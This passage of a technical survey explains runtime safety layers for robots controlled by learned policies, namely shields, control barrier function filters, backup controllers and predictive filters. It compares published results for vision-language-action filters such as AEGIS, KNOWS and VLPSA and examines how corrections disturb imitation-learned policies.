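Suppose a vehicle drives along a row of cells towards a wall. In each step the planner picks a new speed, which may differ from the current one by at most 1, and the vehicle moves that many cells. Its top speed is 3, and the rule is that it must not pass the wall.

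At speed 1 the vehicle is safe with zero cells left, because it can choose speed 0 next and stay where it is. At speed 2 it needs one cell, because it has to slow to speed 1 and move one cell before it can stop. At speed 3 it needs three cells, two for the step at speed 2 and one for the step at speed 1. In general, a vehicle at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 cells.

The backward search finds these numbers without the formula. The first round marks speed 2 with zero cells left and speed 3 with zero or one cells left, because the vehicle hits the wall in the next step even with the hardest braking. The second round adds speed 3 with two cells left, because braking from there leads to speed 2 with zero cells left, which is already marked. The third round adds nothing, so the search ends with four dangerous states.

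Now the vehicle is at speed 2 with three cells left, and the planner asks for speed 3.

| Next speed | Cells left after the move | Cells needed at that speed | Inside the winning region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | No |

The shield outputs 2, the permitted speed closest to the request. Speed 3 would have put the vehicle in the last free cell, which does not break the rule in that step. A one-step check would have allowed it, and the vehicle would have hit the wall in the next step. If the planner keeps requesting a higher speed, the shield outputs 1 and then 0, and the vehicle stops just in front of the wall.

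This is the same braking bound, except that the search uses the steps in which the vehicle actually moves, so it avoids the earlier clamp's slight overrun.

### Changing as little as possible

A shield that always output speed 0 would satisfy the rule but make the vehicle useless, so a shield should also change the planner's commands as little as possible. Researchers disagree on how to define "as little as possible".

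The shield designed by Bloem and colleagues may deviate from the original output for at most k steps in a row after a violation. In one test, they attached a shield to a controller for traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. Both roads must have a red light before the green switches from one to the other. The researchers added a bug that occasionally skipped this red phase. When that happened, the shield showed red to both roads for one step and then allowed the controller to give the highway a green light. Keeping the farm road green would also have obeyed the rule in that step, but the shield would then have had to correct the next step as well.

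This design assumes that violations are rare. If a second violation occurs during the k steps, the shield switches to a mode that still enforces the rule but no longer limits how far its output departs from the original. The design therefore suits a well-tested circuit better than a language model that repeats a forbidden request.

Pandya and Wakankar (2020), in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*, compare this definition with others. One minimises the change in each step, while their own minimises the expected total change over a chosen number of future steps. For a robot, the size of a change matters as well as its duration. Counting corrected steps treats outputs of 1 and 2 the same in the vehicle example, so the designer has to specify that 2 is closer to 3.

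Even a minimal correction can leave the planner with wrong information about what happened. In another test by Bloem and colleagues, the shield blocked a data transfer that a faulty circuit had started too early. The circuit continued as though the transfer were under way, so it and the shield were out of sync until the transfer would have ended.

### Shields for agents that learn

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, gradually favouring the actions that earn more reward. On a physical robot, some errors can be expensive. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses a shield both during training and afterwards.

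A shield can be placed before or after the agent. A shield before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. In the vehicle example, the list at speed 2 with three cells left is 1 and 2. A shield after the agent lets it choose freely and corrects only unsafe choices, so a request for 3 becomes 2. The first kind is easy to convert into the second. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) does this by picking one action from the safe list, preferably the agent's choice if it is there.

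Könighofer and colleagues describe the trade-off between giving the agent a list of forbidden actions and correcting its action afterwards. A list leaves the final decision to the agent, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept one. Correction works with almost any algorithm, but it can slow exploration. It can also teach the agent the wrong lesson if the reward for the corrected action is credited to the original one, so training should record the action that the shield sent.

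*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) tested shields on systems including a cruise control and an oil pump. Agents that chose from a list of safe actions outperformed agents whose actions a shield corrected. But the list was in place throughout training, while the correcting shield was added only afterwards. The difference may therefore come more from training with a shield than from where the shield is placed. A trained VLA that outputs seven continuous numbers has no list to choose from, so a shield added to it will usually have to correct its output.

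Some systems, such as a drone in gusty wind, may have no action with zero risk, so Könighofer and colleagues also describe shields that block an action only when its risk exceeds a threshold. Such a shield has to keep track of the risk already taken, because small risks add up. Suppose an action carries a 10% risk of a crash, and the permitted total over four steps is also 10%. A shield that evaluates each step separately might allow the action every time, because the agent could behave perfectly from then on. An agent that takes the action four times then has a 34% chance of crashing.

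### SafeTap: a shield for a robot that takes spoken-style commands

*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) applied the method to a simulated four-legged robot controlled by a language model. A person or a planning model gives an instruction such as "Trot slowly and turn left." Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates it into a fixed string of 17 bits, and the shield checks that string against a 20-bit description of the surroundings.

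| Action (17 bits) | Surroundings (20 bits) |
|---|---|
| Which feet touch the ground now (4) | Terrain: flat, rocky, slippery or soft (2) |
| Which feet touch the ground next (4) | Slope (5) |
| Gait: walk, trot, pace or gallop (2) | Distance to an obstacle (4) |
| Speed from 0 to 15 (4) | Wind (4) |
| Turn, crouch and jump (1 each) | Battery level (4) and a disturbance flag (1) |

An engineer can then write rules about the named fields. For example, the speed must be at most 3 on slippery terrain, and the robot must not gallop on slopes above 8 or jump when the battery is below 2. Other rules span several steps, such as one requiring the robot to return to walking after a disturbance. The shield therefore has a memory of earlier steps, which a plain range check lacks.

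That last rule sets no deadline, so however long a robot goes without returning to walking, it hasn't yet violated the rule. When Bloem and colleagues computed shields for rules of this type, they added a maximum number of steps. A rule for a physical robot should also have such a limit.

The shield guarantees that the robot's commands satisfy the written rules whatever the language model produces, as long as the surroundings stay within the encoded ranges. Rodríguez and Sánchez tested this on four simulated robots, each in 120 random 20-second scenarios. Without the shield, human instructions led to 495 violations in total, and instructions from the planning model led to 560. With the shield, there were none. In a separate test, odd requests such as "Show us how nervous you are" produced 123 unsafe results without the shield and none with it.

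These zeros confirm that the program behaves as proved. They are weaker evidence that the robot is safe, because they cover only violations of the rules the shield enforces. The researchers also counted how often the robot became unstable under odd requests, but reported those counts only for the unshielded version.

The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds of each 20-millisecond control cycle. The language model's reported time of under 4 milliseconds is harder to believe, because models of this kind took seconds per turn in the Anthropic tests described earlier. The figure may be an average over many steps that reused one translation. Rodríguez and Sánchez computed the shields in advance and don't report how long that took.

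The shield made the robot safer but slower. Under the odd requests, it intervened about 7% of the time, and the average speed fell from 10.95 to 7.08 on the 15-point scale. If the 7% refers to control steps, the corrections can account for only about 1 point of that drop, so the commands that the shield left unchanged must also have been slower.

A second copy of the language model wrote an explanation of each correction. Feeding these explanations back to the planning model cut its repeated unsafe proposals by 59%, from an average of 42 to 17. This matches the earlier evidence that planners improve when they are given the reason a command failed. The explanations also help people, since automatically computed shields are often hard to interpret (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025, *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*). But the proof covers only the shield, so the explanations can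 be wrong.

### The number of states

The backward search takes time proportional to the size of the model, which grows very quickly as joints are added. Suppose an engineer divides each joint's motion into 100 positions and 20 speeds. One joint has 2,000 states, two have 4 million, and three have 8 billion. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods can handle billions of states, so three joints are near the limit. A seven-jointed arm would have about 10²³ states.

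Complicated rules also increase the time needed to compute a shield. Bloem and colleagues computed shields for combinations of rules for a circuit that shares a data bus. The simplest combination took 0.1 seconds, a harder one took 242 seconds, and three were unfinished after an hour, although no rule set had more than 23 states of its own. They used a 2015-era laptop, but faster hardware would only postpone the problem because it grows exponentially.

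Engineers can often shrink the model by leaving out anything that doesn't affect the rule. A joint's position limit doesn't depend on the other joints, so a seven-joint arm can use seven small shields instead of one very large one. A rule that the hand must stay clear of a table can't be split this way, because the hand's position depends on nearly every joint.

SafeTap avoids the problem by shielding a few coarse choices and leaving the joint movements to other software. The SafeTap paper expects the method to work with a VLA only if the VLA exposes a similarly discrete set of actions. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) argues that real robots need rules over continuous states and actions, which safety filters also handle.

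### When the model or the rule is wrong

A shield's safety proof covers only the model of the robot, and the real robot may behave differently. Suppose the floor in the vehicle example is slippery, and the vehicle sometimes slides one cell further than its speed should take it. The shield computed for a dry floor still outputs speed 2 when three cells are left. If the vehicle slides, it uses up all three cells and is still at speed 2. It can slow only to 1, so it hits the wall on the next step.

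Adding the slide to the model as a possible move by the opponent fixes this. The vehicle then needs two cells at speed 2 and five at speed 3, and the new shield outputs 1 in the same situation. But the vehicle also drives more slowly on dry floors. A shield that accounts for every conceivable disturbance may hardly let the robot move.

A shield also depends on accurate sensor readings. In SafeTap, the simulator gave the shield the correct terrain type. On a physical robot, other software would have to recognise a wet floor, and if that software misclassified the floor as "flat", the shield would allow a gallop. Rodríguez and Sánchez list sensor noise and the mismatch between coarse categories and the real world among the problems they still have to solve before using hardware.

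The written rule can also fail to express what its author meant. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if the definition of "send" covers every way the program can send one. Likewise, the vehicle's shield keeps it from passing the wall but would let it drive into a person standing in front of the wall.

### Rules that admit no shield

Sometimes the search shows that no shield exists. If the vehicle starts at speed 3 with two cells left, every choice hits the wall. The joint at 0.98 rad in the clamping example had the same problem, since no command satisfied all its limits. Könighofer and colleagues say the practical answer is to lower the safety requirement, if possible. For the joint, this meant braking harder than the preferred limit allowed.

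Rules can also conflict. A vehicle can easily follow either a rule never to stop or a rule never to pass the wall, but no shield can enforce both in a dead end. A handwritten layer may first encounter such a conflict while the robot is moving and do something arbitrary. To catch conflicts earlier, Kim, Corsi and colleagues check in advance that their shield can produce a safe action in every state, a property called realizability.

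Bloem and colleagues found that a rule can be easy to satisfy even when no shield can guarantee short corrections. Suppose an arm may use either its left or its right tool, but must use the same one for the whole task. The planner's first command mistakenly activates both, and the shield selects the left. If all the planner's later commands use the right tool, the shield has to override every one of them, even though the planner made only one mistake.

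## Filters and backup controllers that use the robot's state

A seven-jointed arm has far too many states for the backward search that produces a shield, and a rule such as "do not hit that mug" involves nearly all of its joints. A safety filter enforces this kind of rule by evaluating a formula on the robot's measured state in every cycle.

Fixed caps can't express the rule, because whether the hand hits the mug depends on a combination of joint angles. With the shoulder at 0.5 rad, the hand may clear the mug if the elbow is bent but hit it if the elbow is extended. A cap on the shoulder would have to forbid 0.5 rad in both cases. Speed caps have the same problem, because a hand moving at 0.3 metres per second is harmless half a metre from the mug but can knock it over from a centimetre away. A cap low enough for the last centimetre would slow the arm everywhere. If someone moved the mug,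 an engineer would also have to set the position caps again.

### The safe set and the barrier condition

A safety filter needs a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside it. For the mug, h could be the distance between the hand and the mug minus a minimum clearance.

Like the vehicle in the shield example, a robot can be clear of every obstacle and still be moving too fast to stop before hitting one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) counts a state as safe only if the robot can obey its constraints from then on. For a robot that takes time to brake, h must therefore depend on speed as well as distance. With distance d, speed v and maximum deceleration a, a suitable choice is h = d − v²/(2a), which is another form of the braking bound from the clamping example.

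The function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, in every state, at least one permitted command satisfies this condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −gain × h

Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it must fall more slowly, and at the boundary it must not fall at all. A robot that starts inside the safe set and always obeys the condition therefore never leaves it. The definition in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) allows any strictly increasing function in place of "gain × h", but a constant gain is the usual choice.

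In each cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖command − planner's command‖², subject to the barrier condition and the actuator limits

If the planner's command satisfies the barrier condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter sends the nearest permitted command. When the robot's motion depends linearly on the command, the barrier condition is also linear, and a standard solver finds that command within milliseconds.

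### One joint, then a hand near a mug

Suppose a velocity-controlled joint is 0.1 rad below its upper limit, and the gain is 5 per second. Here h is the distance left, 0.1 rad, and it falls at the speed of the joint:

- −speed ≥ −5 × 0.1
- speed ≤ 0.5 rad/s

If the planner commands 0.8 rad/s, the filter sends 0.5 rad/s. It doesn't change a command of 0.3 rad/s, or one of −2 rad/s, which moves the joint away from the limit. When the joint is 0.05 rad from the limit, the cap is 0.25 rad/s. The filter enforces the same inequality as the PR2's proportional soft limit, so for a single joint a CBF adds nothing to a well-written clamp.

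The benefit appears when the hand can move in more than one direction. Suppose the hand is 2 centimetres outside the mug's clearance zone, and the planner commands 0.2 metres per second towards the mug and 0.2 sideways. With the same gain, the hand may approach at no more than 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 metres per second. The nearest permitted command is 0.1 towards the mug and 0.2 sideways, so the hand slides past the mug. Scaling the whole velocity to meet the same limit would also halve the sideways speed, and at the edge of the zone it would stop the hand. A second obstacle adds a second inequality to the same problem.

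Finding a valid h is the harder part. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller et al., 2026) compares CBFs with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method that searches backwards from unsafe states on a grid, much as shield synthesis does. The search finds approximately the largest safe set, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A CBF takes less computation to find but usually covers only part of that set, so a filter that uses it may forbid some safe motions.

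### Switching to a backup controller

An older approach leaves the planner's commands alone until the last safe moment and then replaces the planner. Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001), as summarised by Crenshaw (2008), describes a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture, and it belongs to a wider family of methods called runtime assurance.

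*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the simplest form of the rule. A monitor predicts the state that the planner's command would produce one time step ahead. The state counts as safe if the backup controller could still recover from it. The planner's command goes to the motors if the predicted state is safe, and the backup controller's command replaces it if not.

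Suppose a joint is moving towards its limit at 0.6 rad/s, and the backup can brake at up to 2 rad/s². The joint needs at least 0.6² / (2 × 2) = 0.09 rad to stop. It moves 0.006 rad in a 10-millisecond cycle, so the monitor lets the planner continue at this speed until less than 0.096 rad is left. The backup then brakes at its maximum rate. A CBF with a gain of 5 would start slowing the joint 0.12 rad from the limit.

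As with openpilot's safety board, the safety argument doesn't depend on the planner, which can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot flying an F-16 in May 2016 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A backup system called Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

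The requirements for Auto GCAS put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, the developers therefore had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they became uncomfortable. From the results, they decided that an activation was not a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to recover. Robot operators can also disable a backup controller that interrupts too much, so its timing affects safety as well as convenience.

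A switch needs a rule for returning control to the planner. If it does so as soon as the state is safe again, the planner may immediately drive the robot back towards the boundary, and the two controllers then alternate rapidly. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators. A latched design avoids it by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition holds, such as a full stop or an operator's approval.

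The backup controller also needs a condition it can maintain indefinitely. Ground vehicles and most arms can stop, and an aeroplane can circle, but a walking humanoid has to finish its current step before it can stop.

Gradual correction can preserve more of the task than switching. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a Franka arm that had to pick up an open bag without spilling its contents. The switching filter prevented spills but also kept the learned policy from lifting the bag. With a CBF-style filter, spill-free successes rose from 38% to 80% of attempts.

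### Predictive filters

A Simplex monitor needs to determine whether the backup could still recover. A predictive filter answers this by planning the recovery in every cycle. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) describes the procedure:

1. Predict the state after one cycle of the planner's command.
2. From that state, search for a sequence of commands that leads to a known safe condition, such as standstill, without breaking any limit on the way.
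3. If the search succeeds, send the planner's command and store the sequence.
4. If it fails, send the next command from the last stored sequence.

The filter only lets the robot enter states from which it has a verified way to stop. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) replaces the yes-or-no test with an optimisation. If the planner's command has no safe continuation, the filter searches for the closest command that has one. A simpler variant, model predictive shielding, simulates one fixed backup manoeuvre instead of searching for the best one.

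This approach avoids computing a large safe set in advance, since a small one, such as "at rest and clear of obstacles", is enough. However, it requires more computation at run time. If an arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop and each step lasts 10 milliseconds, the filter has to find a 30-step plan before the next cycle. Schoellig and colleagues note that the planning problem is also nonconvex for a robot with nonlinear motion, so a solver may be slow or miss a solution. Hobbs and colleagues add that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise, and that a plan checked only at separate instants could in principle break a limit between them.

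### AEGIS: a barrier filter after a VLA

A CBF needs the obstacle's position and shape, but a VLA takes camera images as input. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) introduces AEGIS, a filter that estimates the obstacle's position and shape without retraining the VLA.

At the start of an episode, a vision-language model (a neural network that answers questions about images) receives the instruction and a camera image. It names the one object the robot is most likely to hit, for example "red milk carton". A second network finds that object in the image, and depth cameras turn the region into a cloud of 3D points. AEGIS discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre as probable errors, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around it.

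A second ellipsoid surrounds the gripper assembly. The function h is the gap between the two ellipsoids, and the gain is 10 per second. The filter runs 20 times a second, each time finding the motion closest to the VLA's output among those that satisfy the barrier condition. This takes about 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of the cycle.

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues created a benchmark called SafeLIBERO. They made two versions of each of 16 simulated household tasks, one with an extra object near the target and one with it directly in the robot's path. Each of the 32 scenes had 50 random arrangements, for a total of 1,600 episodes. The VLA was π0.5, and they ran the whole test twice, once controlling only the hand's translation and once controlling its rotation as well.

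| Setting and measure | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only: episodes without a collision | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Translation only: tasks completed | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Translation and rotation: episodes without a collision | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Translation and rotation: tasks completed | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The filter raised task success because an object that the robot knocks over can block the target, but it lowered success on the longest tasks when the robot also controlled rotation. On a physical Franka arm, the filtered policy avoided the obstacles that the unfiltered one hit, but Hu and colleagues give no rates for those trials.

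AEGIS comes with a theorem that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, provided that the vision-language model has chosen the right obstacle, the point cloud is accurate, both ellipsoids completely enclose the things they represent, and the robot starts clear of the obstacle. With rotation under control, the robot still collided in 31% of episodes, so either the assumptions often failed or the collisions involved something the theorem doesn't cover. Discarding a fifth of the points makes complete enclosure uncertain, because those points may include a real handle or spout.

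Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception, and some to parts of the arm the filter does not guard. Later work suggests the unguarded parts matter more than this implies.

### What the 2026 filters changed

Three later systems kept the barrier condition and changed the parts of the robot that it covers or the way it handles moving hazards.

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, a filter that handles moving objects. AEGIS chooses and locates its obstacle only once, so the ellipsoid stays behind if the object moves. KNOWS, which guards only the gripper, tracks every movable object in the scene and treats all of them as obstacles except the one the robot is reaching for. It identifies that object from the VLA's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the image influences the output. Reading these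 weights takes less than a millisecond. When obstacles moved, the robot collided in about 27% of episodes with KNOWS, averaged across four groups of tasks, compared with 76% with no filter and 71% with a filter that received the true obstacle position at the start but never updated it.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends AEGIS to the rest of the lower arm. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, each with its own inequality in the same optimisation. The filter follows a patch of pixels from one image to the next and shifts the hazard's ellipsoid accordingly, rather than detecting the hazard again. In tests with a stationary hazard and five patterns of hazard motion, the collision rate fell from 65.6% to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for AEGIS. A small physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and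 11 of 16 without it.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, describe a filter that covers the whole arm and any object in the gripper. It builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space and solves Poisson's equation over the free space. The solution is zero on every obstacle surface and positive everywhere else, so the filter can use it as h for the whole scene instead of choosing an obstacle. The filter then applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object.

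| Filter | Parts guarded | Hazards in the test | Episodes with a collision, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS (Hu and colleagues) | Gripper | Stationary | 82.9% and 31.1% |
| KNOWS (Park and colleagues) | Gripper | Moving | 76% and 27% |
| Multi-link filter (Agarwal) | Gripper, wrist and forearm | Mostly moving | 65.6% and 27.3% |
| VLPSA (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Whole arm and held object | Stationary | 76.9% and 8.8% |

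All the figures come from simulation, and the rows use different scenes or rules for counting collisions, so only the two numbers within a row are directly comparable. However, two of the groups also re-ran AEGIS on the stationary benchmark, and collisions occurred in 31% of Agarwal's episodes and 27% of Wilkinson and colleagues' episodes. AEGIS's benefit is therefore well established.

The re-runs also help explain the remaining collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues gave AEGIS the correct name of the obstacle, so choosing the wrong obstacle can't explain the 27% collision rate they measured. When they made their own filter ignore the held object, its collision rate rose from 8.8% to 23.3%, close to that of AEGIS. The robot often carries something past the obstacle in this benchmark, and a filter that protects only the gripper lets the carried object hit it. Protecting the wrist and forearm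 had a smaller effect in Agarwal's stationary test, cutting collisions from 31.3% to 25.2%.

VLPSA completed 55.5% of tasks, more than the unfiltered policy's 49.1% but fewer than AEGIS's 68.1% under the same rules. The two filters had about the same share of episodes that were both successful and free of collisions. An operator who cares most about preventing damage and injuries would still prefer VLPSA, since a robot that stops short of its goal usually does less harm than one that hits something.

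Wilkinson and colleagues also ran VLPSA on a physical Franka arm. The system used two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, updated its safety function h at 40 Hz and filtered commands at 150 Hz. In one long trial, the arm twice placed a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, and h stayed positive throughout. These demonstrations show that the method can run in real time, but they are too few to establish a failure rate.

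### When no command satisfies the filter

The barrier condition and the actuator limits can conflict. Suppose an object approaches the hand at 1 metre per second, h is 0.05 metres and the gain is 5 per second. The gap may then shrink at no more than 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 metres per second, so the hand must retreat at 0.75 metres per second or faster. If the arm can retreat at only 0.5, the optimisation has no solution. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for fast obstacles.

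The conflict also arises without any moving object. As with the PR2's soft limits, the joint slows down too late if the gain is too high for its braking ability. The function h = d − v²/(2a) avoids this by accounting for the braking distance.

A valid CBF can't have this problem, because its definition requires a permitted command in every state, but designers often choose h from the geometry alone and never check it against the motors' limits. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that find such conflicts in advance, but only for systems with linear dynamics. An arm's dynamics are nonlinear, so its designers need simulation or a more cautious h.

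The filter therefore needs a fallback, and the 2026 systems use different ones. KNOWS commands the hand to stop. Agarwal's filter runs the VLA's original command and logs the event, so it gives no protection when the conflict is worst. Stopping is better for a stationary hazard, although a moving hazard can still hit a stopped arm.

The actuator limits should appear both in the filter's optimisation and in the clamp that follows it. If only the clamp enforces them, it could slow a necessary retreat from 0.75 to 0.5 metres per second without the filter accounting for the change.

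### Delay and wrong models

The barrier condition describes continuous motion, but a filter acts only once per cycle. In the one-joint example, the permitted speed of 0.5 rad/s would cover the remaining 0.1 rad in 200 milliseconds. If the next command came after 300 milliseconds, the joint would be 0.05 rad past its limit. The gain multiplied by the cycle time must therefore stay below 1, and preferably far below. For AEGIS, this product is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the gripper can close up to half of the remaining gap in a single step.

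Old information about the hazard has a similar effect. An object moving at 1 metre per second travels 2.5 centimetres between two updates of VLPSA's safety function. For slow objects, the accuracy of the position estimate can matter more than how often it is updated. The hazards in Agarwal's tests moved at 5 centimetres per second, and the collision rate stayed between 22.8% and 24.8% whether the filter updated their position 20 times a second or once a second. The tracker's position error was nearly 5 centimetres at every update rate.

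The filter also needs a model of how the robot responds to a command. AEGIS assumes that the hand moves at exactly 0.2 times the commanded value. Agarwal's filter predicts the forearm's motion from the hand's, but the arm's own controller may move the joints differently to produce the same hand motion. This mismatch may be one reason the robot still disturbed the hazard in 18% of episodes in one moving-hazard test, even when the simulator supplied the hazard's exact shape and motion.

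Predictive filters depend on the model even more, because errors accumulate over the whole plan. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that small deviations can leave the filter without any valid plan. They add a second optimisation that always has a solution. It allows the smallest possible violation of the limits and steers the robot back to states where the ordinary filter works. Designers can also build a bound on the model error into the safe set, but this makes the filter more conservative, just as allowing for a slippery floor does in the shield example.

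### Perception from the same kind of network

The optimisation in AEGIS is independent of the VLA, but another large neural network identifies the obstacle, and both networks may fail on the same unusual scene. In six of the 624 episodes of one test, the vision-language model in Agarwal's filter produced a plausible but wrong name, so the filter guarded the wrong object. The error wasn't visible in the average collision rate. In such a case, h stays positive and every inequality holds while the arm hits the real hazard.

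KNOWS relies on the VLA to identify the target, so if the VLA heads for the wrong object, the filter may take that object as the target and remove it from the obstacles. When no object clearly stands out, KNOWS treats everything as an obstacle, which helps when the VLA's signal is weak but not when the VLA is confidently wrong. Park and colleagues found that weak attention to the correct object early in an episode was a good predictor of failure, so the filter's information is likely to be worst when the policy most needs correcting.

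Nakamura and colleagues' bag-lifting filter learns its model of the robot, and its estimate of what counts as a spill, from the same camera images that the policy uses. It can therefore enforce rules that can't be expressed as a distance, but it has no formal guarantee.

These designs conflict with Kim and colleagues' requirement that a guardrail share as little as possible with the model it checks. VLPSA comes closer, because it builds its map from laser scanners and depth cameras and treats anything solid as an obstacle. But a neural network identifies the objects that the arm is allowed to touch, and the filter clears them from the map. The filter also can't protect an object that no sensor has detected. Fixed caps on position, speed and effort need only the joint and motor sensors, so they should stay in force below any filter that relies on cameras.

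## How a learned policy behaves when its commands are altered

When a safety filter changes a learned policy's command, the policy has to continue from wherever the changed command takes the robot. Ordinary planning code can compute a new path from almost any position, but a learned policy may not be able to, because its training covers only some of the positions the robot can reach.

Most VLAs learn by imitation. People steer the robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces their actions from the same camera images and joint angles. Suppose every demonstration moves the hand in a nearly straight line from a sponge to a basket, and a filter alters the commands so that the hand moves 15 centimetres to the left to pass a bottle. The camera now shows a view that no demonstration contained, so the network's next output may be little better than a guess.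 That output can move the hand somewhere even less like the demonstrations, or back towards the bottle, where the filter diverts it again.

With the filter on, the robot visits states that differ from those in the training data, which researchers call a distribution shift. The filter can cause this shift even when it works perfectly.

### An obstacle in every run

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a physical Franka arm. It tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, with a filter built like AEGIS. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or push a drawer shut, and in every run an obstacle blocked the direct path.

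Each policy trained on 200 demonstrations per task. Fifty of these always took the direct path, and the other 150 came from one of three sets:

- more direct paths, with obstacles in view but not in the way
- varied paths, such as curves and detours to the left or right, with no obstacles
- detours over and around an obstacle that blocked the path

The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed the task.

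| VLA and task | Direct paths, no filter | Direct paths, filter | Varied paths, filter | Obstacle detours, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The filter prevented all collisions. Without it, the policies trained on direct paths hit the obstacle in every run, including those counted as successes. But with the filter, π0.5 completed each task only once in 20 attempts, and its average score for partial progress on the sponge task fell from 0.38 to 0.13 out of 1, so it usually failed early. GR00T performed better than π0.5 with the filter. Its success rate on the drawer task fell from 70% to 40%, but it completed one more run of the sponge task than it had without the filter.

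The more varied demonstrations raised collision-free success to between 65% and 90%, with the same filter and the same amount of data. Huang and colleagues support this with a short proof about the distance between two sets of states, a number that measures how much they differ:

distance(mixed data, filtered runs) ≤ (1 − β) × distance(direct paths, filtered runs) + β × distance(varied paths, filtered runs)

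β is the share of varied demonstrations, which is 0.75 in this experiment. If the direct paths were at a distance of 0.9 from the states in filtered runs and the varied paths at 0.5, the mixed data would be at most 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6 away. The proof treats the states in filtered runs as fixed, although they change with the policy. Being closer to those states also doesn't guarantee success. The proof gives a reason for the approach, but the evidence for it comes from the experimental runs.

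Further tests suggest that variety matters more than quantity. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still reached success rates of 60% and 50% on the sponge task with the two varied sets, against 5% with direct paths. Success also rose when the same number of demonstrations covered more ways around the obstacle. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. A π0.5 policy trained on obstacle detours for the sponge and direct paths for the drawer closed the drawer without a collision in 65% of runs.

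The better policies still needed the filter to avoid every collision. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80% of runs after training on varied paths and 65% after training on obstacle detours. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%. With the filter on, all four rates were 100%.

Part of the improvement may come from fewer corrections rather than better recovery after each one, because a policy that avoids the obstacle by itself in 80% of runs gives the filter much less to correct than one that always hits it. Huang and colleagues' four measures don't include how often the filter intervened, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

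A policy can sometimes complete its task even when its commands are corrected. In *CarryOn* (2026), a physical robot had learned to move a carrot without obstacles. With an obstacle in its way, it completed none of 20 runs without contact, but with a shield it completed all 20. The same system's results on a simulated benchmark are closer to Huang and colleagues'. With one VLA, violations occurred in 17.2% of episodes under the shield, compared with 42.0% under an adapted version of AEGIS, but violation-free success rose only from 12.3% to 14.8%. Most of the episodes that the shield made safe must therefore have failed for another reason. The effect of corrections on task success seems to depend on the policy, the task and the size of the detour, so each combination needs its own test.

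### Slowing the robot along its own path

If the trouble comes from pushing the robot into unfamiliar positions, a filter can avoid it by changing only the robot's speed. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents such a filter, called PACS. It scales all joints together, as described earlier for a single command, but over a whole action chunk. The arm follows the path the policy chose but may slow down or stop along it.

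PACS works in four steps:

1. Convert the action chunk into a series of joint positions and compute the fastest smooth trajectory through them that respects the joints' limits.
2. Up to 1,000 times a second, take the next short piece of that trajectory and add a braking manoeuvre that stops the arm further along the same path.
3. Compute all the space the arm could occupy during this motion, and all the space that a nearby person or object could reach in the same time. The second calculation allows for the object's top speed and acceleration, measurement errors and sensor delay.
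4. If the two spaces don't overlap, execute the next piece and store the braking manoeuvre. If they do, execute the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

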